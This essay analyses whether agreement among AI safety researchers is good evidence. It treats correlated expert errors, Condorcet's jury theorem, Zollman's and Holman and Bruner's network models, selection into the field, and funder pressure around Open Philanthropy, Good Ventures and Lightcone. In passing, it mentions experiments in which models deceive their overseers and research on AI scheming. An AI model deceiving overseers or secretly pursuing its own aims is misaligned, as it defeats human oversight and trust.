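m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 20 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so m is 20/6.7, or about 3. As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ, or about 3.3, and adding more experts of the same kind cannot raise it above that.

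| Correlation | 5 experts | 20 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The value of 0.3 is an assumption for this example. Nobody is known to have measured ρ for AI safety, and a modest change in ρ makes a large difference. At 0.05, the same 20 experts would count for about 10.

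Measuring how far people's errors are shared would require many forecasts by the same people that could be checked against known outcomes. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way. Forecasts of nearer events, such as benchmark scores or the passage of laws, could give a rough estimate, though people whose errors on these are independent might still make the same error about extinction.

In an old model of voting, one person is an opinion leader, and everyone else copies the leader with probability c and otherwise forms an independent view of the same average quality. Two followers' errors are related only when both copy, which happens with probability c², so their correlation is c². A correlation of 0.3 therefore requires each follower to copy about 55 per cent of the time. That seems high for specialists writing about their own research, but quite believable for the same people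 on a subject they have only read about.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The idea that larger groups judge more reliably goes back to the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered people voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. If each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority is more likely to be right in a larger (odd-numbered) group, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 65 per cent of the time in a group of 3, 75 per cent in a group of 11, and 98 per cent in a group of 101.

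Later versions allow for common causes. In one, voters share evidence that is usually helpful but sometimes misleading. Suppose the evidence is helpful in 80 per cent of cases, and each voter is right 70 per cent of the time when it helps and 30 per cent of the time when it misleads. A single voter is then right in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62 per cent of cases overall.

A very large group of these experts will almost always be right when the evidence is helpful, and almost always wrong when it isn't. Adding experts therefore improves the group's reliability only up to 80 per cent, which is the chance that the evidence is helpful.

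The effective number gives nearly the same answer. In this example the correlation between errors is about 0.11, so the group can never count for more than about nine independent experts. A majority vote of nine independent people, each right 62 per cent of the time, would be right 77 per cent of the time. The match is not exact because the formula applies to averages, while Condorcet's theorem is about votes.

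Experts who are both competent and independent are hard to find, because people usually become competent by learning the established methods and facts of a subject. Any flaw in those methods will then mislead all of them. Asking people without that training would avoid the shared error but introduce many new ones. A sensible reader wants some experts from neighbouring fields, who know enough to judge the argument but were trained elsewhere.

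### When researchers share results too quickly

In the jury theorems, the evidence voters receive does not depend on what they think. Researchers have to look for evidence, and they usually look where they expect to find something. Ties between researchers can shape those expectations and so affect which evidence anyone collects.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with a computer model in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In the model, medical researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher uses the treatment she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. The researchers get evidence about the new treatment only when someone uses it, so if they all give it up by mistake, they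 will never find out.

In his example, four researchers start by putting the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The last two try it. It really is better, but both are unlucky and get results that count slightly against it. If all four see both results, their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below one half, so the group abandons the better treatment for good.

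The chance of two such unlucky results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would still have been about 0.56 and she would have run another trial.

Zollman then simulated three larger arrangements, 10,000 times each. In the cycle, each researcher sees only two neighbours' results. The wheel adds one person in contact with everybody, and in the complete network everyone sees all the results. Researchers found the better treatment most often in the cycle and least often in the complete network. With ten researchers, and success rates of 50.1 per cent for the new treatment and 50 per cent for the old, they found it in about 97 per cent of runs in the cycle and about 89 per cent in the complete network.

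He also tested every possible network of three to six people. In general, groups with fewer connections were slower but more often right. In those groups, results that were poor by chance reached only a few people, so someone was usually still testing the new treatment when better results came in.

A similar case occurred in medicine in 1954, when a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria, and persuaded most of his colleagues to drop the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. He had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Few people took the theory seriously again until the late 1970s, and Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it was right.

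A second version of the model, from 2010, let researchers consider many possible success rates instead of two. The result was the same, but a good idea could also survive if some people started with strong opinions and gave them up slowly. Combining stubbornness with poor communication was worse than either alone, because the group stayed divided for too long.

### How often the effect appears

The advantage of keeping researchers apart turns out to be fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the 2007 model with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. They found a benefit only when the problem was hard in three ways:

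- the two options were almost equally good
- there were few researchers
- each collected little data before updating.

Zollman had mostly set the new treatment's success rate at 50.1 per cent. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage was below two percentage points once the rate reached 51 per cent, and it vanished at 52.5 per cent. In a group of 100, with the original 50.1 per cent, the complete network succeeded in 99.12 per cent of runs and the cycle in all of them. The cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds to succeed, compared with 20 for the complete network. A gain of less than one percentage point would rarely justify waiting almost a hundred times as long.

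Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, but it can in others. They cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which some participants are biased and only try to persuade the rest, and in that model better-connected groups do better. They also point out that a group can protect a promising idea without hiding data from anyone, either by demanding more evidence before dropping a theory or by having some members keep exploring the one that looks worse.

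Zollman has largely accepted the correction. In his review *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), he writes that the value of diversity in these models depends critically on how hard the problem is. He adds that several laboratory experiments, in which people searched for good solutions to a puzzle, fit the claim that limiting information can sometimes help.

AI safety seems to meet the conditions better than most fields. Its approaches are hard to compare, data about future systems are scarce, and only a few dozen people may work on a given method. But the model requires evidence that eventually shows which option is better. It therefore fits a choice between two ways of making AI systems safer much better than a belief about extinction, which nobody can test in repeated trials. People in the field also value speed because they expect powerful AI soon, and sparse networks are slower.

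A dominant funder may do more harm here than frequent communication. In the model, researchers who talk constantly can still choose different treatments if their starting beliefs differ enough. But if one funder chooses for all of them, every trial ends when that funder loses confidence, however little the researchers talk. The remedy would then be to make funding decisions separately, as in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's procedure, and researchers could still share everything they find.

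### The argument against the network

Critics of the field can combine these ideas into a short argument:

1. Grants, boards, job moves and shared ideas connect the organisations.
2. These ties make their members' errors more alike.
3. When errors are alike, agreement is weak evidence.
4. So agreement among these organisations is weak evidence that they are right.

The field's most famous agreement is the CAIS statement of May 2023, which called for the world to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Its signatories included the heads of the leading AI companies, Stuart Russell of CHAI, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

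The first premise is true of only some of these people, such as Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who both had long-standing ties to Open Philanthropy. Hinton and Bengio had made their names in mainstream computer science decades earlier and did not owe their standing to effective altruism. But Hinton and Bengio knew each other, and the company heads shared a commercial interest that could also have biased them.

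The second premise is plausible, but nobody has shown how large the effect is. Funders may have picked people who already agreed, or some people may have kept their doubts to themselves. Signatories may also have followed one another. Economists call this an information cascade, and Zollman illustrates it with a bag of red and blue marbles. People draw a few marbles in private and announce in turn which colour they think is more common. After two or three announcements of "red", even someone who has drawn mostly blue will reasonably say "red", and later announcements add almost no information. Anyone who signed the CAIS statement after it was published could see who had already signed.

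But ties can also correct errors. A colleague who reads your draft may remove your worst mistake while also making your views more like hers. Under the formula, if discussion among 20 experts raises the correlation between their errors from 0.1 to 0.3, their average becomes more accurate only if discussion also cuts the variance of each person's error by more than about 57 per cent. A reduction that large is hard to achieve among people who already think alike, and much easier if they start with different information.

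People with similar backgrounds can also reach different views. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has worked on the same problems for as long, but he did not sign and has publicly dismissed fears of extinction.

His absence points to a separate problem with any such list, which is that it names only the people who agreed to sign. The number of names therefore doesn't show what share of experts agree. Condorcet's theorem is about majorities, and the list can't establish a majority because nobody counted the experts who disagreed.

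The third premise is mathematically correct if "weak" means weaker than the number of names suggests, but wrong if "weak" means negligible. Agreement among three independent experts who are each right 70 per cent of the time raises the odds that a claim is true from even to about 13 to 1. If 20 connected experts are worth roughly three independent ones, their agreement still deserves attention.

The conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form, and the outsiders matter more than their number suggests. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 20 connected experts count for 2.99 independent judgements. Adding two more such experts would raise that to 3.01. Adding two equally good experts whose errors were unrelated to anyone else's would raise it to about 5, provided the reader gave them proper weight. Hinton and Bengio were probably not that independent, since they had worked together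 and knew the field's arguments. But their names still add more to the statement than another dozen from Berkeley and Oxford would.

The statement they sign is quite modest. People could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 50. It is also partly a judgement about what the world ought to do, which people can dispute even if they agree on the danger. The signatures are reasonable evidence that the worry extends well beyond effective altruism, but they are little guide to how likely the catastrophe is or whether the network's favoured remedies would work.

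### Agreement from shared evidence

Defenders can object that experts often agree because they have seen the same good evidence. Doctors train in similar schools, read the same journals and apply to the same funders, yet few people are suspicious of their agreement that smoking causes cancer. Hinton told reporters in 2023 that the abilities of recent language models had changed his mind about the danger, and those models were available to everybody.

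Correlated opinions do not prove bias, as the objection says, and the argument against the network, taken strictly, applies to every science. But shared evidence does not make the experts' judgements independent. If twenty people rely on the same study and it is wrong, all twenty are wrong, just as they would be if they had copied a mistaken friend. Their agreement is only as reliable as the study, so a sceptic would do better to read the study than to count the people who cite it.

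A sceptic can do that for smoking, because many groups have independently studied different patients in different countries. The case for extinction risk rests partly on experiments, such as tests in which models deceive their overseers, and partly on arguments about systems that don't exist yet. Outsiders can repeat the experiments, but the arguments are harder to check, and a flaw in one could go unnoticed for years among people who all found the argument convincing when they entered the field.

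## Agreement through selection

People who find the case for extinction risk convincing are much more likely to enter AI safety than people who don't. That alone could lead people in the field to agree, even if none of them had ever changed their mind or hidden a doubt.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 10,000 students hear the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and 30 per cent believe it. If 10 per cent of the believers and 1 per cent of the others enter the field, it gains 300 believers and 70 doubters, so 81 per cent of the entrants are believers. A funder then supports half of the believers (150 people) and a fifth of the doubters (14 people). In a survey of grant recipients, 91 per cent would agree with a claim that 70 per cent of the original students did not accept.

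Selection is often harmless. A cancer charity hires people who think cancer is worth curing, which is uncontroversial because almost everyone thinks so. The premise of AI safety is much more disputed, and outsiders may treat agreement within the field as evidence that the premise is true.

### Who enters and who stays away

Funders do some of the selecting deliberately. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, for example, filters out proposals that do not directly concern catastrophic risks from AI. Career advice has a gentler effect, since a student who reads a guide to AI risk and finds it absurd will probably not apply for a fellowship in the subject.

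Some selection happens simply because people are busy. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing members for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he knew than to vet a stranger, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. The people he knows are probably more likely than strangers to share his views. The AI Alignment Forum, where many researchers publish, requires new members to earn the trust of existing ones. Its moderators say working on alignment professionally is not enough.

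Many sceptics never entered the field. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Academics who stayed away for this reason don't appear in surveys of AI safety researchers, and their objections may never have reached the field's forums.

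The definition of the field can have the same effect. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They argue that this definition conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organisations tend to talk about their subject. It would include research on racial bias in hiring software, for example. If people in the field use a narrower definition, they exclude many researchers who think catastrophic risk gets too much attention, and the remaining researchers agree more.

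### How selection misled cardiologists

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a case in which selection helped to mislead a whole branch of medicine. An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, sets off most heart attacks, so some cardiologists in the 1970s hoped that drugs to suppress arrhythmias would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could also make arrhythmias worse. His group judged a drug by whether patients survived, which took years to measure, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged it by whether the heartbeat became steadier, which took days or weeks.

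Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker test. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the American drug regulator should evaluate such drugs. When Winkle found a potentially deadly side effect and began stricter tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers they still funded published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's panels, and the quicker test became standard even among people with no industry money. In 1989 a large trial reported that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate, the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

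The companies' money gave Morganroth more influence than colleagues had whose methods would have exposed the danger. It did not corrupt him, because he had used the same methods before he worked with the companies.

### Holman and Bruner's model

Holman and Bruner then built a computer model to find out whether selection could mislead a field if money never affected what any researcher believed. They started from Zollman's 2010 model, in which researchers choose between two treatments and share results. In the new version, patients do well 50 per cent of the time without a drug and 45 per cent of the time with it. The model works as follows:

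1. Each of 20 researchers has her own method, which can make either option look better or worse than it is. The success rates she will observe vary around the true ones with a standard deviation of σ, so a larger σ means more varied methods.
2. In each round she tests the option she thinks is better, between 50 and 100 times depending on how productive she is. She then updates her beliefs.
3. A company funds her if her method makes the drug's success rate look more than T higher than it is. In the main simulations T was 0.03, so she would qualify if her method put the rate above 48 per cent.
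4. A funded researcher runs F extra trials per round.
5. Occasionally a researcher leaves and a newcomer takes her place. The newcomer learns the method of an existing researcher, and productive researchers are more likely to be the teacher.

The chance of learning from researcher k is her share of all the trials:

P(k) = Eₖ / (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ)

Suppose 20 possible teachers each run 75 trials per round, and five of them use methods that make the drug look better than it is. A newcomer has a 25 per cent chance of learning from one of the five. If the company pays each of the five to run 100 extra trials, they run 875 of the 2,000 trials and the chance rises to 44 per cent. These methods therefore spread to new researchers even though nobody has switched to them.

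The company can only do this if researchers use different methods. When T is 0.03, about one researcher in 740 would qualify for funding if σ is 0.01, and about one in six would if σ is 0.03. In the simulations, varied methods alone often led researchers to choose the harmful drug. Company funding made this mistake more common, and larger amounts had a larger effect.

Holman and Bruner added to their model an independent funder that supported anyone who ran enough trials. If the funder counted trials that the company had paid for, it rewarded many of the same people a second time and increased the bias. If it ignored those trials, it improved the group's accuracy considerably.

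Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that no company can know in advance how each researcher's method will turn out. In their own model, the company has to learn this from past results, and it still misleads the field. They also question whether an independent funder could reliably tell which work a company had paid for. Their simulations suggest that another funder could counter the company's influence without this knowledge by choosing recipients at random.

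Reviews of real drug trials are consistent with selection. According to Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, company-funded studies favour the company's drug more often than independent studies do, yet their methods are at least as good by the usual measures. Selection is only one explanation, since a company can also tilt a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a poor alternative.

### How well the model fits a philanthropic funder

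Much of the model fits Open Philanthropy's part in AI safety. A funder could choose among varied methods, including MIRI's theoretical work and the experiments that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano favoured. Newcomers learn from established researchers, as they do in the model. Open Philanthropy also had more ways to shape the field than the imaginary company, which can only pay for extra trials. Campos and Schiff list training, conferences, fellowships, internships, and support for academics and independent researchers among the things it funded, and conclude that it could express its strategy and ideology through "numerous channels".

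The result about independent funders may also apply here. A government or new donor that judges applicants by their past work will often be judging work that Open Philanthropy paid for, so it could reinforce Open Philanthropy's choices while appearing to provide a second opinion.

The comparison with drug companies is much weaker when it comes to the funder's motive. A drug company profits if doctors believe in its drug, but Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna have no obvious way to profit from a belief that AI is dangerous, and that belief could even hurt the value of their investments. They also have good reason to want to know if the danger is imaginary, because they would then have wasted a great deal of money. If their premises are right, selective funding probably helps researchers reach the truth sooner. But the field would come to agree whether the premises were right or wrong, so an outsider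 can't tell from that agreement whether they are right.

Some of the researchers who led the 1989 drug trial had industry funding, and they accepted results that went against their own theory. AI safety has no equivalent test for its belief about extinction. Beyermann (2025), in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that drug approval rules also limit selection by the industry, because they restrict how much methods can vary. No comparable rules govern how researchers estimate the risk of extinction.

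A funder can also choose which questions get studied, even if it has no influence on the answers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) gives the example of Coca-Cola, which funds extensive research on the link between inactivity and obesity. The research can be sound and still draw attention away from sugar. Some critics of AI safety similarly complain that work on future catastrophes takes money and attention from people whom AI already harms. The comparison with Coca-Cola is unfair to a philanthropist who sells no AI, but more reasonable for an AI company that would prefer lawmakers to worry about its future products rather than its current ones.

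### Studies of the field's culture

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton University have studied how the field maintains its shared outlook. In a paper for a special issue of *First Monday* on AI and power (Hendrix, 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*), they argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one epistemic community, a network whose members share values, methods and standards of evidence.

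According to CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, Ahmed and colleagues examined four parts of the community's life: online forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A prize, for example, might do both. A prize for the best way to control a dangerous AI system will attract few entries from people who think such systems are a fantasy, and its winners will have a stronger claim to jobs in the field.

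This kind of study can explain how agreement might arise, but it can't show how much of it comes from selection. Ahmed and colleagues chose four sites within the community. To measure the effect, they would have needed a comparison with another field or with people who had left. Their own field also selects people, since someone who believes that the AI safety network deserves its influence is less likely to write for a special issue on AI and power.

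Seth Lazar and a co-author named Nelson made a sharper criticism in the journal *Science*. *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) argues that the field's mainly technical agenda can't deal with the dangers of advanced AI unless researchers also study the society that uses it. Campos and Schiff quote Lazar and Nelson's description of AI safety as a "near-monoculture", and blame it partly on the rationalists, a subculture that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky and his blog. That description is a judgement, not a measurement, but the complaint is precise enough to check against the field's papers.

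According to Transformer, AI safety researchers can train, find funding and publish without dealing with academia. This suits people who expect very powerful AI within a few years and think journals are too slow. In a 2023 forum post, Krueger listed reasons that researchers outside universities had given him for not publishing at mainstream machine-learning conferences. One was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, sometimes reinvent existing methods. A reviewer from outside the network could easily have pointed this out.

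### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics. They collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 on either subject. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

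In one study, 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined authors in the same category. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected, a real but modest difference from the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels had been random.

Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two fields. They found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few very well-connected authors and would exist without any divide between safety and ethics.

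Their method also builds some separation into the results. It labels authors by the keywords in their papers and links them if they have co-written a paper, so two people who have only published with each other must get the same label. Even so, 51 per cent of the authors in the network had a mixed record, which is hard to reconcile with two completely separate communities.

Co-authorship is a weak proxy for belief. People write papers together because they share a laboratory, a supervisor or a set of skills, so co-authors can disagree completely about the risk of human extinction, while people who agree about it may never collaborate. The keywords identify subjects, so someone who protects image-recognition software from attacks could count as a safety author without having any opinion on extinction. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the network publishes,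 and it measures distance between two fields rather than agreement within either.

The two fields look less divided when compared by what their papers discuss. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, analysed the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers concentrated on injustice and existing harms, while safety researchers concentrated on risks from capabilities AI might gain. Both groups were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a two-day event in November 2023, co-organised by Lazar, that brought the two groups together.

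### Disputes inside the network

AI safety has had several serious disputes for years, which would be unlikely in a true monoculture. Campos and Schiff trace many of them to a disagreement about how hard it is to align powerful AI with human values. Some people expect language models to become good enough to do much of the safety research. Others, including Yudkowsky, think alignment is far harder, and that relying on these models will fail and may backfire.

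The two views lead to opposite policies. If solving the problem requires advanced models, somebody has to build them. Yudkowsky's side wants governments to enforce a pause in developing advanced AI until a technical solution is in sight. Since 2023 some members of the network have campaigned publicly for a pause, while others have gone to work for the companies whose development of advanced AI it would stop.

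People in the network also disagree about OpenAI and Anthropic. Some think the two companies take the risks much more seriously than competitors such as Meta. Others think they have done more than anyone to speed up dangerous progress, and doubt that their safety research makes up for it. Lightcone Infrastructure, which is central to the network, closed one of its main programmes partly because it feared that it had helped to accelerate AI. Closing a programme is a bigger sacrifice than arguing on a forum, so it is better evidence of real disagreement.

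Researchers also criticise one another's scientific work. Dan Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided", and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. His complaint supports both sides, because he is a prominent dissenter who thinks that funders' tastes have shaped the field. Transformer also reports a critique of research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. The critique accepts that the risk is serious, but warns that a small, overlapping group writes most of the papers and may read too much into the results. It compares this with the study of language in apes 50 years ago, when researchers' hopes influenced what they saw.

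Open Philanthropy also funded both sides of some of these disputes. It supported MIRI for years even though Holden Karnofsky and his allies were more optimistic about alignment than MIRI was, so it did not fund only groups that agreed with it.

These disputes are strong evidence against uniformity in strategy but much weaker evidence against selection, because nearly everyone involved believes that AI could cause a catastrophe. If a field selects people for one belief, they should agree on it but may disagree about everything else. Their disagreements still matter a great deal to governments, which have to choose between policies and would learn little from hearing only that AI might be dangerous.

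*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked researchers to answer from their own understanding and not to defer to others. This is a sensible way to stop people from repeating what their colleagues think, but it can't correct for selection, since their own views may be the reason they entered the field.

### Worry outside the network

The strongest evidence that selection does not fully explain the agreement comes from people the network did not select. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* notes that in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the catastrophe of machine dominance would come nearer as machines became more capable. This was 40 years before Yudkowsky founded MIRI, so the basic fear does not depend on effective altruist money or the movement's blogs.

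Many more outsiders expressed similar worries in 2023. Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and hundreds of professors signed the CAIS statement on extinction. According to Roytburg and Miller, people in AI ethics, a community that often criticises AI safety, also supported the call for a pause. Saphra says safety has become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, where students can choose many other subjects and do not need Coefficient's approval.

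These people may still have learned the arguments from the network, for example from Nick Bostrom's book. But a professor who reads a book and is free to reject it is much more like one of the 10,000 students in the invented example than one of the grant recipients. Her agreement is therefore better evidence that the argument persuades people who did not already believe it.

Like the list of signatories, though, these examples leave out professors who considered the argument and remained unconvinced.

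Training programmes could measure selection within the field much more directly. MATS, for example, could ask all applicants how likely they think an AI catastrophe is before choosing among them. If the successful applicants were already more worried than the rest, selection would explain at least part of their agreement. If their answers moved closer together during the programme, selection would not explain that change. They might have seen good evidence, heard good arguments or learned which opinions were safe to express.

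## Whether dependence on a funder silences disagreement

If MATS fellows learned which opinions were safe to express, some of their agreement would come from pressure. People under pressure change or withhold their views because they fear losing money or standing, so they may give misleading answers even to direct questions. Selection leaves everyone free to speak honestly, and an outsider can at least learn what people in the field believe by asking them.

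The case that pressure operates in AI safety runs roughly as follows:

1. Many AI safety organisations depend on one funder.
2. They know what that funder believes.
3. They expect open disagreement to cost them money.
4. So they keep some of their disagreement to themselves.

A simple formula shows why dependence matters:

expected cost of speaking = Δp × D × B

Here B is the organisation's yearly budget, D is its dependence ratio, and Δp is how much it thinks speaking out would raise its chance of losing the funder's support. Suppose two organisations each spend $5 million a year, and each thinks a critical article would raise that chance by five percentage points. The expected cost of publishing is $225,000 for an organisation with a dependence ratio of 0.9 and $50,000 for one with a ratio of 0.2. If each values the article at $100,000 to its mission, only the less dependent one will publish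 it. Because Δp is the organisation's own estimate, it can stay silent even when its fear is unfounded.

### What grantees know about the funder's views

Some recipients clearly depend on one funder, as CAIS did in 2023 and Resolution does now. Others, such as the professors at CHAI, would keep their salaries without the grants. Grantees have had ways to learn Open Philanthropy's views, since it explained its reasoning at length in its early years and its staff still post on the forums that grantees read. But its main donors' preferences have been harder to predict since 2024, when Good Ventures stopped funding several subjects.

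In *An update from Good Ventures*, the foundation said these subjects made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It took responsibility for the decision to stop funding them, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made, and explained that supporting so many causes had stretched its leaders too thin. It also wrote that the decision was "not reflective of the value of" the affected grantees' work.

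The announcement did not list the subjects. Open Philanthropy's one example of a new area that Good Ventures would not enter was research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern. Readers pieced together other subjects, including the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, from what they had heard. Dustin Moskovitz answered questions online for some time but chose not to explain individual decisions because he thought every detail gave critics more to attack.

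His caution is understandable in a donor who receives so much criticism. It may also make grantees more cautious, because people who don't know where a line is tend to stay well away from it. Even if grantees don't know exactly what their funder believes, a vague idea of what might annoy the donors could silence more people than a published list of forbidden subjects.

In October 2025, Good Ventures relaxed some of these limits and became willing to consider work on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and some research on the long-term future. It still judged many of these proposals case by case, so the rules were not much clearer to applicants.

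### What grantees fear

The best-known account of fear in the field comes from Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp. Their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk" argued that the study of existential risk relied on a narrow "techno-utopian" approach and lacked a rigorous method. It also argued for democratic decisions about such risks. Cremer wrote at the time that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom the pair had chosen for their expected scepticism.

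According to Cremer, she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish. Some people tried to stop the paper, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. Senior scholars told the pair in private that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cut off money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Other people thanked them privately but did not want their names connected with the criticisms.

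This is first-hand testimony about what people said to Cremer and Kemp, but it is much weaker evidence about how funders behave. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp did not know whether the fears were justified. She did not name the scholars, so nobody else can ask them. Some may have thought the paper was bad and found it easier to warn Cremer and Kemp about money than to say so.

One reader pointed out that Kemp's institution, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so there was no grant to cut. But Cremer's institute, FHI, did receive money from Open Philanthropy. William MacAskill responded by offering to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. This is evidence against the idea that the movement's leaders wanted to punish critics, though Cremer and Kemp had already taken the risk by then.

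The anonymous essay *Doing EA Better* (2023), published soon after FTX collapsed, made the broader complaint that "deep" criticism, which challenges the movement's basic beliefs or distribution of power, greatly reduces a person's chance of funding. The contributors, about ten members of the movement, wrote that critics had learned to disguise objections as naive questions. They also wrote that each of them had reached most of the essay's criticisms independently.

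The ten people belong to one movement and read the same forums, so their accounts are not independent. Their anonymity is consistent with their claim, but it also prevents readers from checking whether any of them ever lost a grant.

A sceptical reader asked for examples, other than Cremer and Kemp, of critics who had suffered, and mentioned his own published critique of GiveWell. The essayists replied that few examples could be expected because frightened people don't publish. That is true, but there would also be few examples if hardly anyone was frightened. The replies to the essay contained better evidence: several people said they had kept quiet about particular issues because they feared losing funding or access to the community.

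Funders may struggle to see this fear. A contributor to *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA* suggests that funders mostly work with people who broadly agree with them and feel safe enough to object to details. Because funders rarely meet people with more serious disagreements, they may conclude that everyone speaks freely.

Fear of losing funding can lead critics to withhold details that a funder needs to identify a problem, as happened in the comments under Open Philanthropy's review of its work in 2023. A commenter accused Open Philanthropy of promising money to an AI safety project and then reducing the grant when another funder also offered support. The commenter would not name the project, partly to protect its chances of future funding. Open Philanthropy's staff could not identify the case, and one of them asked for details and offered an anonymous feedback form.

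The commenter had confused the order of events and later apologised. Open Philanthropy had not broken a promise, although it had offered less because the project already had money from elsewhere. The accusation had stood in public when names could have settled it quickly, so secrecy can hurt the funder as well as the people who fear the funder.

### What Lightcone lost

Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in Berkeley, runs the forum LessWrong and a conference centre called Lighthaven. It is the clearest example of an AI safety organisation that lost Good Ventures' funding for reasons connected with opinions. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) records grants of $2.96 million over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory projects and $370,000 was an exit grant for Lightcone's other work. Open Philanthropy had therefore begun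 to reduce its support before Good Ventures announced its withdrawals in 2024.

The rest of the story comes mainly from Lightcone itself. In an appeal for donations in late 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure reported that Good Ventures would no longer accept Open Philanthropy's recommendations to fund Lightcone. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, attributed this to a rule against funding almost any work that built up the rationalist community, and to concern for Moskovitz's reputation. He also believed that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still thought LessWrong deserved funding. Because he was asking for money, he had a reason to present the decision as unrelated to the quality of his work.

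Moskovitz's remarks support part of Habryka's explanation. Moskovitz objected that rationalists' habit of judging ideas separately from the people who hold them made room for people with extreme opinions. He also didn't want to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He complained that people had exaggerated the importance of reputation, and stressed the time and energy that controversial grants took and the responsibility he felt for them.

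A grantee can therefore lose money because of whom it associates with. But Moskovitz objected to opinions that had little to do with AI safety, and he did not describe the decision as punishment for criticism. Most people would accept that a donor may refuse to pay for events he finds offensive. A grantee might still conclude that it should avoid anything that could embarrass him, including justified criticism of his foundation.

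Habryka told Moskovitz that the changes had made people more afraid to speak. Moskovitz accepted this, wrote that he had not intended to have "a chilling effect", and promised to reduce it if he could. His admission is some evidence of the effect because it did not help his case, but he was relying on Habryka's impression of other people's feelings.

It is also hard to measure how much the withdrawal itself cost Lightcone. Its budget had fallen from about $8 million a year to $3 million, but most of that change began in 2023, after FTX collapsed. Lightcone returned about half of the money it had received from FTX and spent more on legal fees. To help pay the settlement, it gave up part of its future support from Jaan Tallinn.

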